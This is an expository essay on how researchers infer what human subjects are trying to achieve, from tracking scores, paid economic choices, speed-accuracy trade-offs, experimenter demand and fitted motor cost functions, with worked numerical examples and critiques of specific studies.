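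This runs the inverse calculation forwards. The experimenter chooses the weights, works out the best gain and sees whether the subject adopts it. In the simple system with random disturbances, the best gain for a weight $Q$ on error and $R$ on stick movement is

$$K=-a+\sqrt{a^2+\frac{Q}{R}}$$

Suppose $a$ and $R$ are both 1 and the experimenter tries three values of $Q$. One imaginary subject cares only about the score. Another cares about the score but also finds moving the stick tiring, which adds a private penalty of 1 to the official $R$. A third ignores the score.

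| Weight on error, $Q$ | Gain if only the score matters | Gain with a private cost of effort | Gain if the score is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.58 | 3 |
| 15 | 3 | 1.92 | 3 |
| 120 | 10 | 6.81 | 3 |

A change in gain rules out the third subject but doesn't distinguish the other two, who both push harder whenever errors are penalized more heavily. Miller's result therefore shows that his subject was sensitive to the score, but not that the score was all the subject cared about.

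The size of the gains is more informative than their direction. The tired subject falls short of the best gain by roughly a third under every scoring rule, and an experimenter who assumed a private cost of effort would calculate the same cost of 1 each time. A subject with slow reactions would probably show a different pattern. Pushing hard in response to old information makes the marker overshoot, so this subject might match the best gain when it was low and fall well short when it was high. An experimenter who used only one scoring rule could not tell tiredness from slowness.

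A subject who can see a running score can also do well without understanding how it is calculated. Miller's subject could have pushed a little harder, seen whether the reading improved, and adjusted again. Someone who follows the reading under several sets of weights probably wants a good reading, whatever it measures, rather than any particular balance between accuracy and effort. If the experimenter switched the display off, that person might go back to tracking in whatever way came naturally.

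Subjects can respond to a score and still have other concerns. Tanck and Stokes describe a 1952 experiment in which Bahrick, Fitts and Rankin offered subjects money for tracking while they also did arithmetic. Time on target went up and arithmetic performance went down. The subjects evidently responded to the money, but the decline in arithmetic suggests that they had been putting some effort into the arithmetic before, which the tracking score alone would not have shown.

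### When nothing changes

Muckler, Obermayer and Webster (1966), in *Studies in optimal behavior in manual control systems*, examined how four performance criteria affect compensatory tracking with a rate control. Such a comparison can reveal less about what subjects are trying to do when the best behaviours under the criteria are more similar, and they can be surprisingly similar.

As in Sherman's result, if a subject's errors follow a bell curve centred on the target, the gain with the smallest $\sigma$ gives the best mean absolute error, mean squared error and time on target. A subject who pursued each score in turn would therefore track in the same way as one who ignored the score. The best way to track differs between these scores only if the subject can change the shape of the error distribution, for instance by accepting a few large misses in return for more time on target. Miller's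 scores avoided this problem because they penalised stick movement, and the best gain depends on the size of the penalty.

Changing the scoring rule may change the best behaviour without making the old behaviour score noticeably worse than the new best. In the simple system, raising $Q$ from 15 to 24 raises the best gain from 3 to 4, but a subject who stays at 3 scores only about 3% worse than the best possible. That difference is easy to miss when scores vary from run to run. Psychologists call this the problem of flat maxima. A null result could then mean that the subject ignored the score, or that the subject tried to improve it but couldn't detect any benefit from a higher gain.

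Raising $Q$ from 3 to 120 makes a much better experiment. A subject who keeps a gain of 3 does 50% worse than necessary when $Q$ is 3 and 61% worse when $Q$ is 120. If behaviour still doesn't change, the experimenter can reasonably conclude that the subject doesn't care about the score, doesn't understand how to improve it or can't make the necessary movements. Asking the subject to push harder, without mentioning any score, would test whether they can make the movements.

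Without such checks, a null result may reveal little. In a 1954 experiment that Tanck and Stokes also recount, Noble told subjects how their tracking compared with the standard they supposedly needed to meet to pass a test, and their time on target did not change significantly. They may not have cared about passing, they may already have been doing their best, or they may have reduced their larger errors without spending more time on target.

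## Paid choices, and subjects who try to please the experimenter

Economists usually try to fix a subject's objective before an experiment begins, by offering money that depends on the subject's choices. Vernon Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, called this approach induced value theory. He had worked it out in seminars at Purdue University in the 1960s. In a market experiment, the experimenter might promise a buyer $5 for the first unit of an imaginary good and $3 for the second. The units are worthless outside the laboratory, but a buyer who wants money should buy one unit at a price of $4 and two at $2. Because the experimenter chose the amounts, they know how much the buyer wants the good.

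This works only under certain conditions, which *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists* (Harrison, 1994) takes from a later paper by Smith. Subjects must always prefer more money to less (nonsatiation). Their pay must depend on what they do (saliency), so a flat fee for turning up isn't enough. The pay must outweigh whatever else they like or dislike about the task (dominance). Smith also wanted subjects to know only their own payoffs, so that envy and generosity wouldn't affect their choices, though this matters mainly when one person's choices affect another's pay.

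Dominance is the hardest condition to check. In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980), Smith conceded that payment fixes only the gross value of an action. The net value stays unknown because the experimenter can't observe how burdensome the subject finds thinking, calculating and acting. Suppose a trade would earn a buyer 2 cents, but the buyer would pay 4 cents to avoid the nuisance of trading. The buyer doesn't trade, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the market has failed to find a profitable deal. To cover the nuisance, Smith paid subjects a small commission, which was 5 cents a trade in two of his experiments. This is a sensible precaution, but it assumes that subjects would pay less than 5 cents to avoid the nuisance.

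### Nearly flat payoffs

Flat maxima can hide a tracker's response to a score, and they are a problem for paid choices too. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, raised this objection to a well-known set of bidding experiments. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. The experimenter privately tells each bidder what the object is worth to them, and the winner keeps the difference between that value and the bid. A higher bid is more likely to win but leaves less profit.

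Suppose there are four bidders, with values drawn evenly between $0 and $10, and all of them care only about their average earnings. Economists call such bidders risk-neutral. In theory each should bid three quarters of their value, but real subjects consistently bid more. If the other three follow the theory, a bidder who adds 50 cents to the best bid loses very little:

| Value of the object | Best bid | Expected profit | Expected profit if the bid is 50 cents higher |
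|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $2.25 | 2.0 cents | 1.2 cents |
| $6 | $4.50 | 32.4 cents | 29.6 cents |
| $9 | $6.75 | 164.0 cents | 158.1 cents |

The bidder whose object is worth $3 can bid anything from nothing to $3 and lose at most 2 cents on average. An experimenter who records only how far bids are from the prediction would count a bid far from it as strong evidence against the theory. Harrison argued that measuring the expected money lost is more natural, and that by this standard the evidence wasn't strong enough to reject the simple models of bidding.

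Cox, Smith and Walker, who had run many of the experiments, replied in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* (1992) that Harrison had reported only median losses. A typical bid has little chance of winning, so it costs the bidder little whatever its size, while the expensive mistakes happen when a bidder has a high value. They quoted the economist Daniel Friedman, who observed that by Harrison's method misbehaviour would look negligible even if four or more subjects bid at random between zero and their own value.

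In one series of experiments, risk-neutral bidding would have earned an average of $48.42 per experiment, but the subjects earned $22.48. In a five-bidder experiment with higher pay, the figures were $119.28 and $42.30. If the risk-neutral figures assume that everybody bids less, no single bidder could have recovered the difference alone.

Their best evidence came from raising the payoffs. If people overbid because mistakes cost them little, they should overbid less when mistakes cost more, and multiplying every payoff by 20 turns the 2.8 cents in the middle row of the table into 56 cents. Cox and colleagues had tripled the payoffs, and later experiments multiplied them by as much as 20. Bids stayed significantly above the risk-neutral prediction, and if they moved at all at the highest payoffs, they moved slightly further from it.

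This also counts against some other motives. Suppose a bidder enjoys winning as much as receiving an extra dollar. At normal pay, the bidder should bid as if the object were worth a dollar more. When every dollar of profit pays $20, the same pleasure is worth only 5 cents of profit, so the bids should come down, but they didn't. Cox and colleagues favoured risk aversion, a willingness to accept a lower average profit for a better chance of winning something. In their model of it, multiplying the payoffs doesn't change the best bid. But a bidder who followed a habit, such as always bidding a little under the value, would also bid the same at every level of pay.

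Cox and colleagues also pointed out that someone who wants only money will choose the best-paying action, however small its advantage. If people ignore small losses but respond to large ones, they must care about something besides money, such as saving effort. So anyone who uses Harrison's objection to defend the idea that subjects want money must accept that they want other things too.

In a later paper, Harrison accepts this and recommends that experimenters state the smallest sum they assume their subjects would care about, and not treat deviations that cost subjects less than that as evidence. He applied the idea to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people seem to contradict standard theory. In the first choice, subjects could take $5 for certain or a gamble with an 89% chance of $5, a 10% chance of $20 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they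 chose between an 11% chance of $5 and a 10% chance of $20. Under the theory, someone who takes the certain $5 should also take the 11% chance of $5, because the first choice only adds an 89% chance of $5 to both options in the second.

When the payoffs were imaginary, 35% of subjects violated the theory. With real money 15% did, and with a payment scheme designed to remove the influence of risk aversion 5% did. Harrison calls the effect of real money very powerful, but each group had only 20 people, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as seven violations against three more than a quarter of the time. Another economist, John Conlisk, had found that about half of his subjects violated the theory when the imaginary prizes were in the millions, and that the violations almost disappeared when the prizes were small but still imaginary. The size of the prizes may therefore matter more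 than whether they are real.

Smith (2002) explains in *Method in Experiment* that every experimental test of a theory also tests assumptions such as "payoffs are adequate", so a researcher who dislikes the result can always blame the pay. Researchers have less room to do this if they decide what pay would be adequate before they see the data.

### Money or right answers

Being right is a plausible rival to money, since most people have had years of schooling in which right answers counted for more than quick ones. Suppose a subject has to make as many choices as possible in a fixed time, earns the same amount for each correct one and must wait a second between choices. The reward rate is then

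$$\text{reward per second}=\frac{\text{accuracy}}{\text{decision time}+1}$$

With one second between choices, a subject who takes 0.3 seconds to choose and is right 60% of the time gives 0.6/1.3, or 0.46, correct answers a second. A subject who takes 1 second and is right 90% of the time gives 0.9/2, or 0.45. At 2 cents per correct answer, the slower subject would earn about 35 cents less over 25 minutes, but would make 75 errors instead of about 460. Even a subject who disliked each error only as much as losing a tenth of a cent would therefore prefer to choose slowly, so an experimenter who sees slow choices learns almost nothing about how much the subject cares about money.

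The figures in this example are close because the subject has only two options. Under the diffusion model, in which evidence builds up to a threshold, a person who can reach 90% accuracy in 1 second could also stop at 67% in 0.14 seconds and earn 0.59 a second. The careful subject would then give up almost a quarter of the possible pay. The experimenter needs to know what else the subject could have done, as with the two trackers and their five errors.

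In *Base-Rate and Payoff Effects in Multidimensional Perceptual Categorization*, Maddox and Bohil (1998) set money against accuracy without involving time. They asked people to sort images into two overlapping categories, and paid more for correct answers in one of them. If a correct A pays 3 points and a correct B pays 1, a subject who wants points should answer A whenever the chance of A is above 25%, while one who wants to be right should answer A only above 50%. For an image with a 40% chance of being an A, answering A earns 1.2 points on average and answering B earns 0.6. People shifted towards the better-paid category, but not far enough to maximise their points. Maddox and Bohil proposed that they were trading reward against accuracy, but people who were slow to learn what the payoffs implied would also shift only partway.

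Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, tested the question with timed choices. Their formula for the reward rate was

$$RR=\frac{1-ER}{DT+T_0+D+ER\cdot D_p}$$

where $ER$ is the share of errors, $DT$ the decision time, $T_0$ the time needed to see the stimulus and press a key, $D$ the wait after every response and $D_p$ an extra wait after an error. A low threshold gives fast but inaccurate choices, and a high one gives slow but accurate choices. Only one threshold maximises the reward rate.

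They derived four predictions. People should be more careful when the wait $D$ is longer, since each opportunity is then scarcer. The thresholds estimated from their choices should match the calculated optimum. Their decision times and error rates should lie on a particular curve, on which nobody ever spends more than about a fifth of the total delay on deciding. And two seconds of waiting after every choice should produce the same behaviour as one second after every choice plus one more after errors. This is surprising, but it follows from rewriting the formula as the time taken per correct answer:

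$$\frac{1}{RR}=\frac{DT+T_0+D+D_p}{1-ER}-D_p$$

The last term is the same whatever the subject does, so the best threshold depends only on the sum of the two waits.

In two experiments, only some of the four predictions held for the participants as a whole, who were on average slower and more accurate than the formula's optimum. All four held among the 30–50% who earned the most. Bogacz and colleagues concluded that a substantial number of people maximise reward rate. That is possible, but selecting people by their earnings favours those whose thresholds were near the optimum, whether or not they were aiming for it.

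To represent a preference for accuracy, the researchers subtract a penalty $q$ for each error, so the numerator becomes $(1-ER)-q\,ER$. In the example with two options, a $q$ of 0.045 is enough to make the slow choice better. This formula fits people's choices better than the original, but adding an adjustable number cannot make the best fit worse.

Poor time estimation could produce the same caution in people who want only money. The best threshold depends on how long the waits are, and people judge time imprecisely. Setting the threshold too low reduces the reward rate more than setting it too high by the same amount. Suppose the signal is clear enough that the best threshold gives 95% accuracy in 0.13 seconds, with a one-second wait. Halving the threshold lowers the reward rate by 7.6%, while raising it by half lowers the rate by only 2.9%. A subject who isn't sure where the optimum is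 should therefore err on the high side, and will look like someone who prefers being right.

In *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, Balci, Simen and colleagues (2010; in print 2011) gave 17 adults time to learn, over 13 to 15 daily one-hour sessions. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots and pressed a key to say whether it was drifting left or right. The share of dots that moved together was 0, 4, 8, 16 or 32%, and each level had its own five-minute block. A correct choice earned 2 cents and a short tone, an error cost nothing, and the wait before the next trial averaged one second. Participants saw their running score after every five trials, much as Miller's subject did while tracking.

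Participants favoured accuracy at first, but this bias shrank greatly with practice. They eventually came close to the maximum reward rate when the signal was fairly clear. An experimenter could have concluded that people value being right or that they want money, depending on whether they looked at only the first session or only the last ones. The instructions, to decide "as quickly and accurately as possible", were as vague as those for the asterisk task and may have contributed to the early bias.

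Balci and colleagues also measured participants' sense of time in a separate task. Participants learned how long a blue square took to change colour, between 1 and 8 seconds, and then tried to reproduce the interval without counting. The researchers found that uncertainty about time could explain the caution that remained after practice. This explanation is more credible because they measured the uncertainty separately instead of inferring it from the choices, though participants may also have disliked making errors.

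Practice doesn't necessarily change what people want, either. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* reports that rats learning a task chose more slowly than was best for immediate reward. Choosing slowly helped them learn faster, and their strategy came close to maximising total reward over training. If Balci's participants did something similar, they may have been cautious early on in order to earn more later.

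Near-optimal pay is also weaker evidence of what subjects are trying to do than it seems. Balci's participants used roughly one threshold for all five levels of difficulty, although each level had its own best threshold. This reduced their earnings by almost nothing, so we can't tell from those earnings whether they failed to notice the differences or didn't think them worth the trouble. *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making* (Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues, 2015) likewise reports near-optimal reward rates when people combined information from several senses, but this would be convincing evidence that they wanted reward only if other strategies would have produced much lower rates.

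A task's timing can make the same person look more or less interested in money. *Optimal or not; depends on the task* describes an experiment in which people came close to the best strategy when the waits between trials were long, though they were still slightly too cautious. Long waits reward caution, so someone who was equally cautious in every task would look nearly optimal with long waits and much too slow with short ones. To rule this out, the experimenter has to vary the waits and check whether the subject's caution changes by the predicted amount.

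### Guessing what the experimenter wants

Subjects may also want the experiment to succeed. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, the psychiatrist Martin Orne (1962) described asking a few acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, to which they responded by asking why. He then asked a similar group whether they would take part in an experiment, and when he told those who agreed to do five push-ups, they asked where to do them.

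Orne then looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave subjects about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each of which required 224 additions, and told them to keep working until he returned. The experimenter gave up before the subjects did, after five and a half hours. Other subjects had to tear each completed sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they also carried on for hours. When Orne asked them why afterwards, they said they had assumed the task had some purpose, such as testing endurance. A researcher who inferred their aims from their output would have wrongly concluded that they wanted to do arithmetic.

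Orne used the term demand characteristics for all the cues from which subjects can infer what the experimenter hopes to find, including the instructions, the equipment, rumours about the study and the experimenter's manner. He thought that subjects generally try to be good subjects, which to many of them means confirming the hypothesis. Asking them afterwards what they had guessed is of limited use, because a subject who admits they saw through the experiment may spoil the data, which neither the subject nor the experimenter wants. So he also suggested describing the procedure to people who had not gone through it and asking how they would have behaved. If their answers match the real results, the cues alone might have been enough to produce those results.

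This can reveal a possible problem but not its size. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) estimated the size by creating demand on purpose. They told some participants that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to do more of something than they normally would, such as giving money away or investing it, and told others that the researchers expected less of it. If the messages push people in the intended directions, and at least as hard as any accidental cue, behaviour without any demand should lie between the two groups' results.

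The same reasoning can be used to bound the effect of a treatment. Suppose an experimenter tests whether a bonus makes people choose faster. Without a bonus, people take 0.83 seconds if the experimenter claims to expect slow choices and 0.80 seconds if the experimenter claims to expect fast ones. With a bonus, they take 0.73 and 0.70 seconds. In the worst case, accidental cues slowed down the group without a bonus and sped up the group with one, or did the reverse. The true effect of the bonus is then between 0.07 and 0.13 seconds, so the wish to please can't account for the whole difference between the groups.

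De Quidt and colleagues ran seven experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 standard tasks. The two messages moved average behaviour apart by 0.13 of a standard deviation, which is small. They also tried telling participants that they would do the researchers a favour by choosing more, or less, than they normally would. These much blunter messages produced an average gap of about 0.6 of a standard deviation. The researchers regard the smaller figure as the better guide to ordinary experiments, since few experimenters openly ask for a particular result.

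That seems reasonable for short, anonymous online tasks like theirs. Orne's subjects had met the experimenter, had given up an afternoon and may have felt a stronger obligation, so the smaller bounds may be too narrow for them. The type of task probably matters too. People can easily give away more money if they think the researcher would like it, but in a perceptual task, such as judging moving dots, they can only pay more attention or change how long they wait before choosing.

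Balci's participants did wait longer in their early sessions, and the bounding method could help explain why. The experimenter could tell half of a new group that slow, careful choices are expected, and the other half that fast ones are. If both halves were equally slow at first, a wish to please the experimenter would be an unlikely cause. A dislike of being wrong, a poor sense of time or an effort to learn would be more probable.

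## Fitting cost functions to movements

When someone reaches for a cup, there is no scoring rule for a researcher to vary, as Miller did with tracking. Researchers who study movement therefore try to recover the cost from the movement itself. The usual procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Write a mathematical model of the moving body part, and often of how much its movements vary by accident.
2. List candidate costs, such as distance from the target or energy used.
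3. Compute the best movement under each candidate, or under a weighted sum of several.
4. Adjust the weights until the computed movement is as close as possible to the recorded one.
5. Keep the weights fixed and predict what people will do in a new situation.

The last step is the real test, because a formula with several adjustable weights can fit many different movements. *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs* (Berniker, O’Brien and colleagues, 2013) describes fitting a cost that can't predict anything new as little more than "a sophisticated exercise in curve fitting".

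### A shot that sometimes strays

The best aim for a shot can depend on whether the subject is minimizing squared or absolute error, as the best cursor position did for the jumping target. Suppose that three shots in four land exactly where the subject aims and the rest land 4 cm to the right. Aiming 1 cm to the left of the target gives the lowest mean squared error, 3 cm² compared with 4 cm² for aiming straight at it, but aiming straight at it gives the lowest mean absolute error, 1 cm compared with 1.5 cm.

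In general, if a shot strays by a distance $L$ with probability $q$, and the cost is the size of the error raised to a power $p$ above 1, the best shift is

$$s=\frac{L}{1+\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/(p-1)}}$$

Another candidate is the inverted Gaussian, $1-e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$ for an error of $x$. It rises like the square for small errors and then levels off, so that one very large miss is about as bad as another. The width $\sigma$ determines where it levels off. With shots that stray one time in four, these costs recommend the following shifts to the left:

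| Cost | Shots stray by 1 cm | Shots stray by 4 cm |
|---|---|---|
| All misses equally bad | 0 mm | 0 mm |
| Absolute error | 0 mm | 0 mm |
| Error to the power 1.7 | 1.7 mm | 6.9 mm |
| Squared error | 2.5 mm | 10 mm |
| Inverted Gaussian, $\sigma$ = 2 cm | 2.4 mm | 2.1 mm |

Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert used this idea in 2004 to infer the cost of aiming errors. They controlled how lopsided their subjects' errors were and measured how the average aim changed. Sherman's result implies that they could not have told the possible cost functions apart if the errors had followed a bell curve.

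The subjects weighted small errors roughly by their square but gave large errors much less weight than that, according to the summary in *A Neuroeconomics Approach to Inferring Utility Functions in Sensorimotor Control* (Körding, Fukunaga and colleagues, 2004). *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks* (Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart, 2015) reports that a power function with an average exponent of 1.67 and an inverted Gaussian with a width of about 2 cm both described the behaviour well. Errors in that experiment reached only about 3 cm, and the two functions differ most for larger errors.

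The feedback people receive can also change the cost they appear to use. In *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*, participants reached for a target while the researchers shifted their movements sideways by lopsided random amounts. Participants who saw their errors compensated for the average shift, as squared error requires. Those who learned only whether they had succeeded compensated for the most common shift. Participants with both kinds of feedback followed the average, even though this made them miss repeatedly. (In the worked case, someone who aims 1 cm to the left never hits the target.)

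*Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing* reports something similar for judgements of time. When the feedback used a skewed measure of error, a skewed cost fitted people's responses well. When another group received feedback based on ordinary error, a squared-error cost gave the best fit for four of the six people, and the skewed cost gave the best fit for none. So a cost fitted in the laboratory may partly describe what people learned to care about from the experimenter's feedback.

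### Choosing between pushes

Körding and Wolpert also worked with three colleagues to measure the cost of effort from people's choices. Five subjects held the handle of a robot that pushed against the hand twice, with forces that differed in size and duration. The subjects then chose which push to feel again, with instructions to pick the one that required less effort.

The researchers considered three simple cost functions: force multiplied by duration, squared force multiplied by duration, and peak force alone. Suppose a subject can push with 8 newtons for 0.4 seconds or 6 newtons for 0.6 seconds. A subject minimising force times duration would choose the first push (3.2 against 3.6). A subject minimising squared force times duration would choose the second (21.6 against 25.6), as would one minimising peak force.

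A computer adjusted one of the pushes until the subject was equally likely to choose either. Repeating this for many pairs gave curves of equally unpleasant pushes. None of the simple costs matched these curves. For pushes shorter than 150 milliseconds, people accepted a longer push only if it was weaker, but beyond 500 milliseconds they accepted pushes that were both longer and stronger. They even preferred a two-second push to a one-second push. Körding and colleagues suggest this was because longer pushes also built up more slowly, which gave the arm time to adjust.

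The curves were similar for all five people, and a researcher who assumed a cost function from the start would probably have missed their odd shape. Choices show only which push is worse, not by how much, so to put numbers on the cost, Körding and colleagues had to assume that two identical pushes in a row cost twice as much as one. Because they told subjects to choose by effort, the results describe what feels effortful, but not how much accuracy someone would give up to avoid that effort.

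### Reaching for a bar

When people move a hand between two fixed points on a level surface, the path is almost straight and the speed rises and falls smoothly. Several quite different costs predict this. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, distinguished between these costs by letting 20 people choose their own end point. Subjects looked at a vertical bar 2.5 metres high, closed their eyes and quickly touched any point on it with a fingertip. Each person made 100 reaches from five starting postures.

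The researchers modelled the arm as two rigid segments moving in a vertical plane, without random variability. They took eight candidate costs from earlier work, including the jerkiness of the hand's path, the turning forces at the joints, the mechanical work those forces do, and the smoothness of the joints' rotation. For a given set of weights on these costs, a program computed the best reach from each posture. A second program compared these reaches with the person's average ones, changed the weights and started again. One round could take a few minutes, and the whole analysis required about 10,000 computed reaches.

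The best-fitting cost was mainly a mix of mechanical work and joint smoothness, which on average contributed about 40% and 35% of the total. Fifteen of the 20 people clearly fitted this pattern. Berret and colleagues then used the same mix for everyone and compared it with the single costs. The mix had the smallest area between computed and recorded paths, but joint smoothness alone predicted the end point better, to within about 5 cm, against 8 cm for the mix and 11 cm for work. With smoothness alone, however, some of the computed paths curved the wrong way, and with work alone they curved too much, while the mix got their shape about right. A researcher interested only in end points could reasonably have concluded that people care about smoothness alone.

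The comparison also somewhat favoured the mix of costs, because Berret and colleagues had derived its weights from the same reaches used in the comparison. For some stretches of the bar, the cost of reaching was less than 10% above that of the best point, so the cost gave people little reason to choose one place over another.

Two people behaved differently from the rest. One touched points all over the bar, and the other became much more variable halfway through. The method still assigned each of them a cost with no mechanical work term, though the fits were among the worst, with errors of about 6 cm. Berret and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can detect people with a different objective. But it would also have assigned a cost to someone who was bored and touching the bar at random.

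### Along the edge of a cliff

Berniker and colleagues tested whether a cost function fitted to a person's behaviour in one setting could predict that person's behaviour in others. Eight people pushed or pulled a fixed handle to steer a cursor up and down while it crossed a screen in about 1.7 seconds. The cursor moved like an 80 kg mass. Landing exactly on the target at the far side earned 100 points, and the score fell with the square of the error.

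The simplest setting had no further complications. Another added a cliff, where a force of 65 newtons pulled the cursor down whenever it dropped below the middle of the screen. Two more combined the cliff with small or large random jolts. The points for landing were the same in every setting, so if a person's dislike of effort also stayed the same, their movements in the other settings should have been predictable from those in the simplest one.

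The researchers set the cost of missing the target to its actual value in points. They then fitted seven numbers to each person's behaviour in the simplest setting, which were six weights on position, speed, force and changes in force, and one for the person's variability. They used these to compute the best behaviour in the other settings. For each of the eight people, they compared four features of the actual and computed behaviour, which made 32 comparisons per setting. The table gives averages for two features and the number of comparisons with a statistically significant difference.

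| Setting | Mean height above the middle, actual and predicted (cm) | Strongest downward push, actual and predicted (N) | Mismatches out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, used for fitting | 1.80, 1.65 | 7.2, 3.8 | 19 |
| Cliff | 2.06, 2.19 | 12.1, 7.6 | 25 |
| Cliff and small jolts | 3.73, 5.33 | 49.9, 39.1 | 29 |
| Cliff and large jolts | 4.99, 6.69 | 59.5, 51.8 | 27 |

The general pattern carried over. The fitted costs correctly predicted that people would keep further from the cliff when there were jolts, and further still when the jolts were large. But people in the noisy settings stayed closer to the edge and pushed harder than predicted. The average correlation between actual and predicted paths was at least 0.88 in every setting, but that isn't very impressive given that the paths start above the target and come down to it.

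The mismatches don't show that people's sense of effort changed. There were already 19 in the setting used to fit the formula, so the formula was wrong before the task became harder. It was also applied far outside the range of the data it was fitted to. The strongest downward pushes averaged about 7 newtons in the simplest setting and about 60 with large jolts. A cost based on squared force treats the larger push as almost 70 times as much effort, which may be much too high or too low. The predictions also assume that people know how large the jolts are. Someone who underestimates them will go closer to the edge even if they care just as much about falling.

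Berniker and colleagues concluded that they could neither confirm nor rule out a constant sense of effort. They mention that subjects may have needed more practice, though they analysed only the last 200 successful trials in each setting, by which time behaviour had stabilised. People may also use more complicated cost functions, different ones for different tasks, or none at all. Since any behaviour is optimal under some cost function, the researchers suggest comparing how well candidates explain the data and gradually refining them, which seems more realistic than looking for a single true one.

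### Steering with muscle signals

Sensinger and colleagues had more success with a narrower question: whether the cost function Körding and Wolpert had found for aiming errors would also describe people using a much less precise control. Their 24 subjects gripped a post while electrodes on the forearm measured muscle activity, which set the speed of a cursor on a screen. Some artificial arms work in a similar way. Subjects had to follow a slowly moving wave, and their typical error was about 1 cm even without added disturbances, compared with 0.025 cm in the earlier study.

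During most of the experiment, the computer displaced the visible cursor by random amounts drawn from a skewed distribution, and the researchers recorded how far people shifted their aim. The researchers compared six candidate cost functions. Three were fixed: an equal penalty for every miss, absolute error, and squared error. The other three had adjustable parameters: a power function, an inverted Gaussian, and a weighted sum of absolute and squared error.

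People's shifts fell between those that absolute and squared error recommend. All three adjustable costs fitted better than either of these, and the main analysis found no significant difference among the three. (In a direct comparison, the power function did better than the weighted sum.) The fit alone therefore couldn't decide between the power function and the inverted Gaussian, but comparing the fitted numbers across the two studies could:

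| Cost | Körding and Wolpert | Sensinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Power function, exponent | 1.67 | 1.69 |
| Inverted Gaussian, width | 2.03 cm | 17.3 cm |

The exponent hardly changed, while the width of the inverted Gaussian grew more than eightfold. An inverted Gaussian with the original width penalizes misses of 6 cm and 12 cm almost equally, which these subjects evidently didn't. Sensinger and colleagues therefore recommend the power function for pointing and tracking tasks.

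This is good evidence against an inverted Gaussian of fixed width, but weaker evidence that people use the same cost function in different tasks. The two studies used different people, so they show only that the averages agree. An exponent also has no units, so someone could have the same exponent in both tasks but find a 1 cm miss terrible with a finger and acceptable with a muscle-controlled cursor. The instructions may have mattered too. Sensinger and colleagues asked people to stay as close to the wave as possible "on average", and someone who took this literally would centre the average cursor position on the wave, as someone minimising squared error would.

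Sensinger and colleagues' main reservation is that their method assumes optimal control. If people don't respond to the disturbances in the way that minimizes their actual cost, the method recovers a different cost that their response would have minimized. They also note that the added disturbances may have made people distrust the display, try less hard or become more cautious, and that they tested only six candidate formulas, so another might fit better.

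### Fitting beliefs at the same time

A mistaken belief can look like an unusual cost, as with the cursor that stopped 20 mm short of its target. Suppose a subject in the stray-shot example minimises squared error but thinks one shot in six strays, when the real figure is one in four. This subject should aim 6.7 mm to the left. Someone with the correct belief and an exponent of 1.69 should aim 6.8 mm to the left, so a researcher who assumes that everyone knows the true odds will infer an exponent of about 1.69 for both.

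People misjudge their own accuracy. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* compared the scatter of people's fast reaches with the scatter implied by their choices, and found large, systematic differences.

An experimenter can distinguish the two subjects by making shots stray half the time. For every exponent above 1, the best aim is then exactly halfway, 2 cm to the left, so a subject who consistently aims somewhere else probably misjudges the odds. This test doesn't detect a subject who misjudges only rare events.

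Newer methods use the whole movement instead of just the average aim. Schultheis and colleagues calculate how probable a recorded movement is under a given set of costs and noise levels, which they write together as $\theta$:

$$p(x_{1:T}\mid\theta)=p(x_1\mid\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t},\theta)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at moment $t$, such as the cursor's position, and $x_{1:t}$ is all the states up to that moment. For each $\theta$, the method first computes the best way to estimate the position from blurry vision and the best way to act on that estimate. It then predicts each new position from the earlier ones, and a good $\theta$ makes the actual positions probable.

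The experimenter knows where the cursor was, but the subject acted on their own estimate of its position, which the experimenter cannot observe. The method therefore keeps a running estimate of what the subject believed. If the subject suddenly pushes left, one likely reason is that the cursor seemed too far to the right, and the method adjusts its estimate accordingly. It also accounts for people's larger movements being more variable and their judgments of larger stimuli being less precise. These effects make an exact calculation impractical, so Schultheis and colleagues approximate the probabilities with bell curves.

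In their examples, they inferred only the costs and treated the noise as known, because researchers often understand the noise much better than the costs. The same calculation can in principle estimate both, as Straub and Rothkopf did for people following a moving blob. In a Bayesian version, researchers start with a range of plausible values and find every combination that remains plausible given the data. They can then see whether the experiment has distinguished a dislike of effort from an expectation that targets will be nearby.

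These methods assume that people choose the best action given their beliefs and costs. They don't model habits separately, so they may infer that someone who always drifts a little to the left expects shots to stray to the right.

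## Testing an inferred goal with disturbances and with known instructions

Fitting a cost function to someone's movements always produces an answer, even if the person was moving at random, so an experimenter needs a way to tell when an inferred goal is wrong. One way is to disturb the quantity the subject supposedly cares about and see whether the subject cancels the disturbance. Another is to tell subjects what to aim for and check whether the method can recover that goal from their behaviour.

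### Whose error?

In a compensatory tracking task, the experimenter calls the distance between the moving marker and the fixed mark the error. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, objected that this distance is just part of what the subject sees, and that the subject can keep it at any value they like. A pilot who wants to lose height makes no error by keeping the artificial horizon above its centre mark, and neither does a helmsman who steers several degrees away from the reading on the chart because he knows the compass is inaccurate.

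If a subject holds the marker in the wrong place, the experimenter can only stop and persuade them to hold it somewhere else. Subjects usually comply, and experimenters then assume in their analysis that the subjects want the marker on the mark. In Powers's view, this replaces the subject's purpose with the experimenter's and hides the subject's ability to choose where to hold the marker, which he considers one of the most important things about people.

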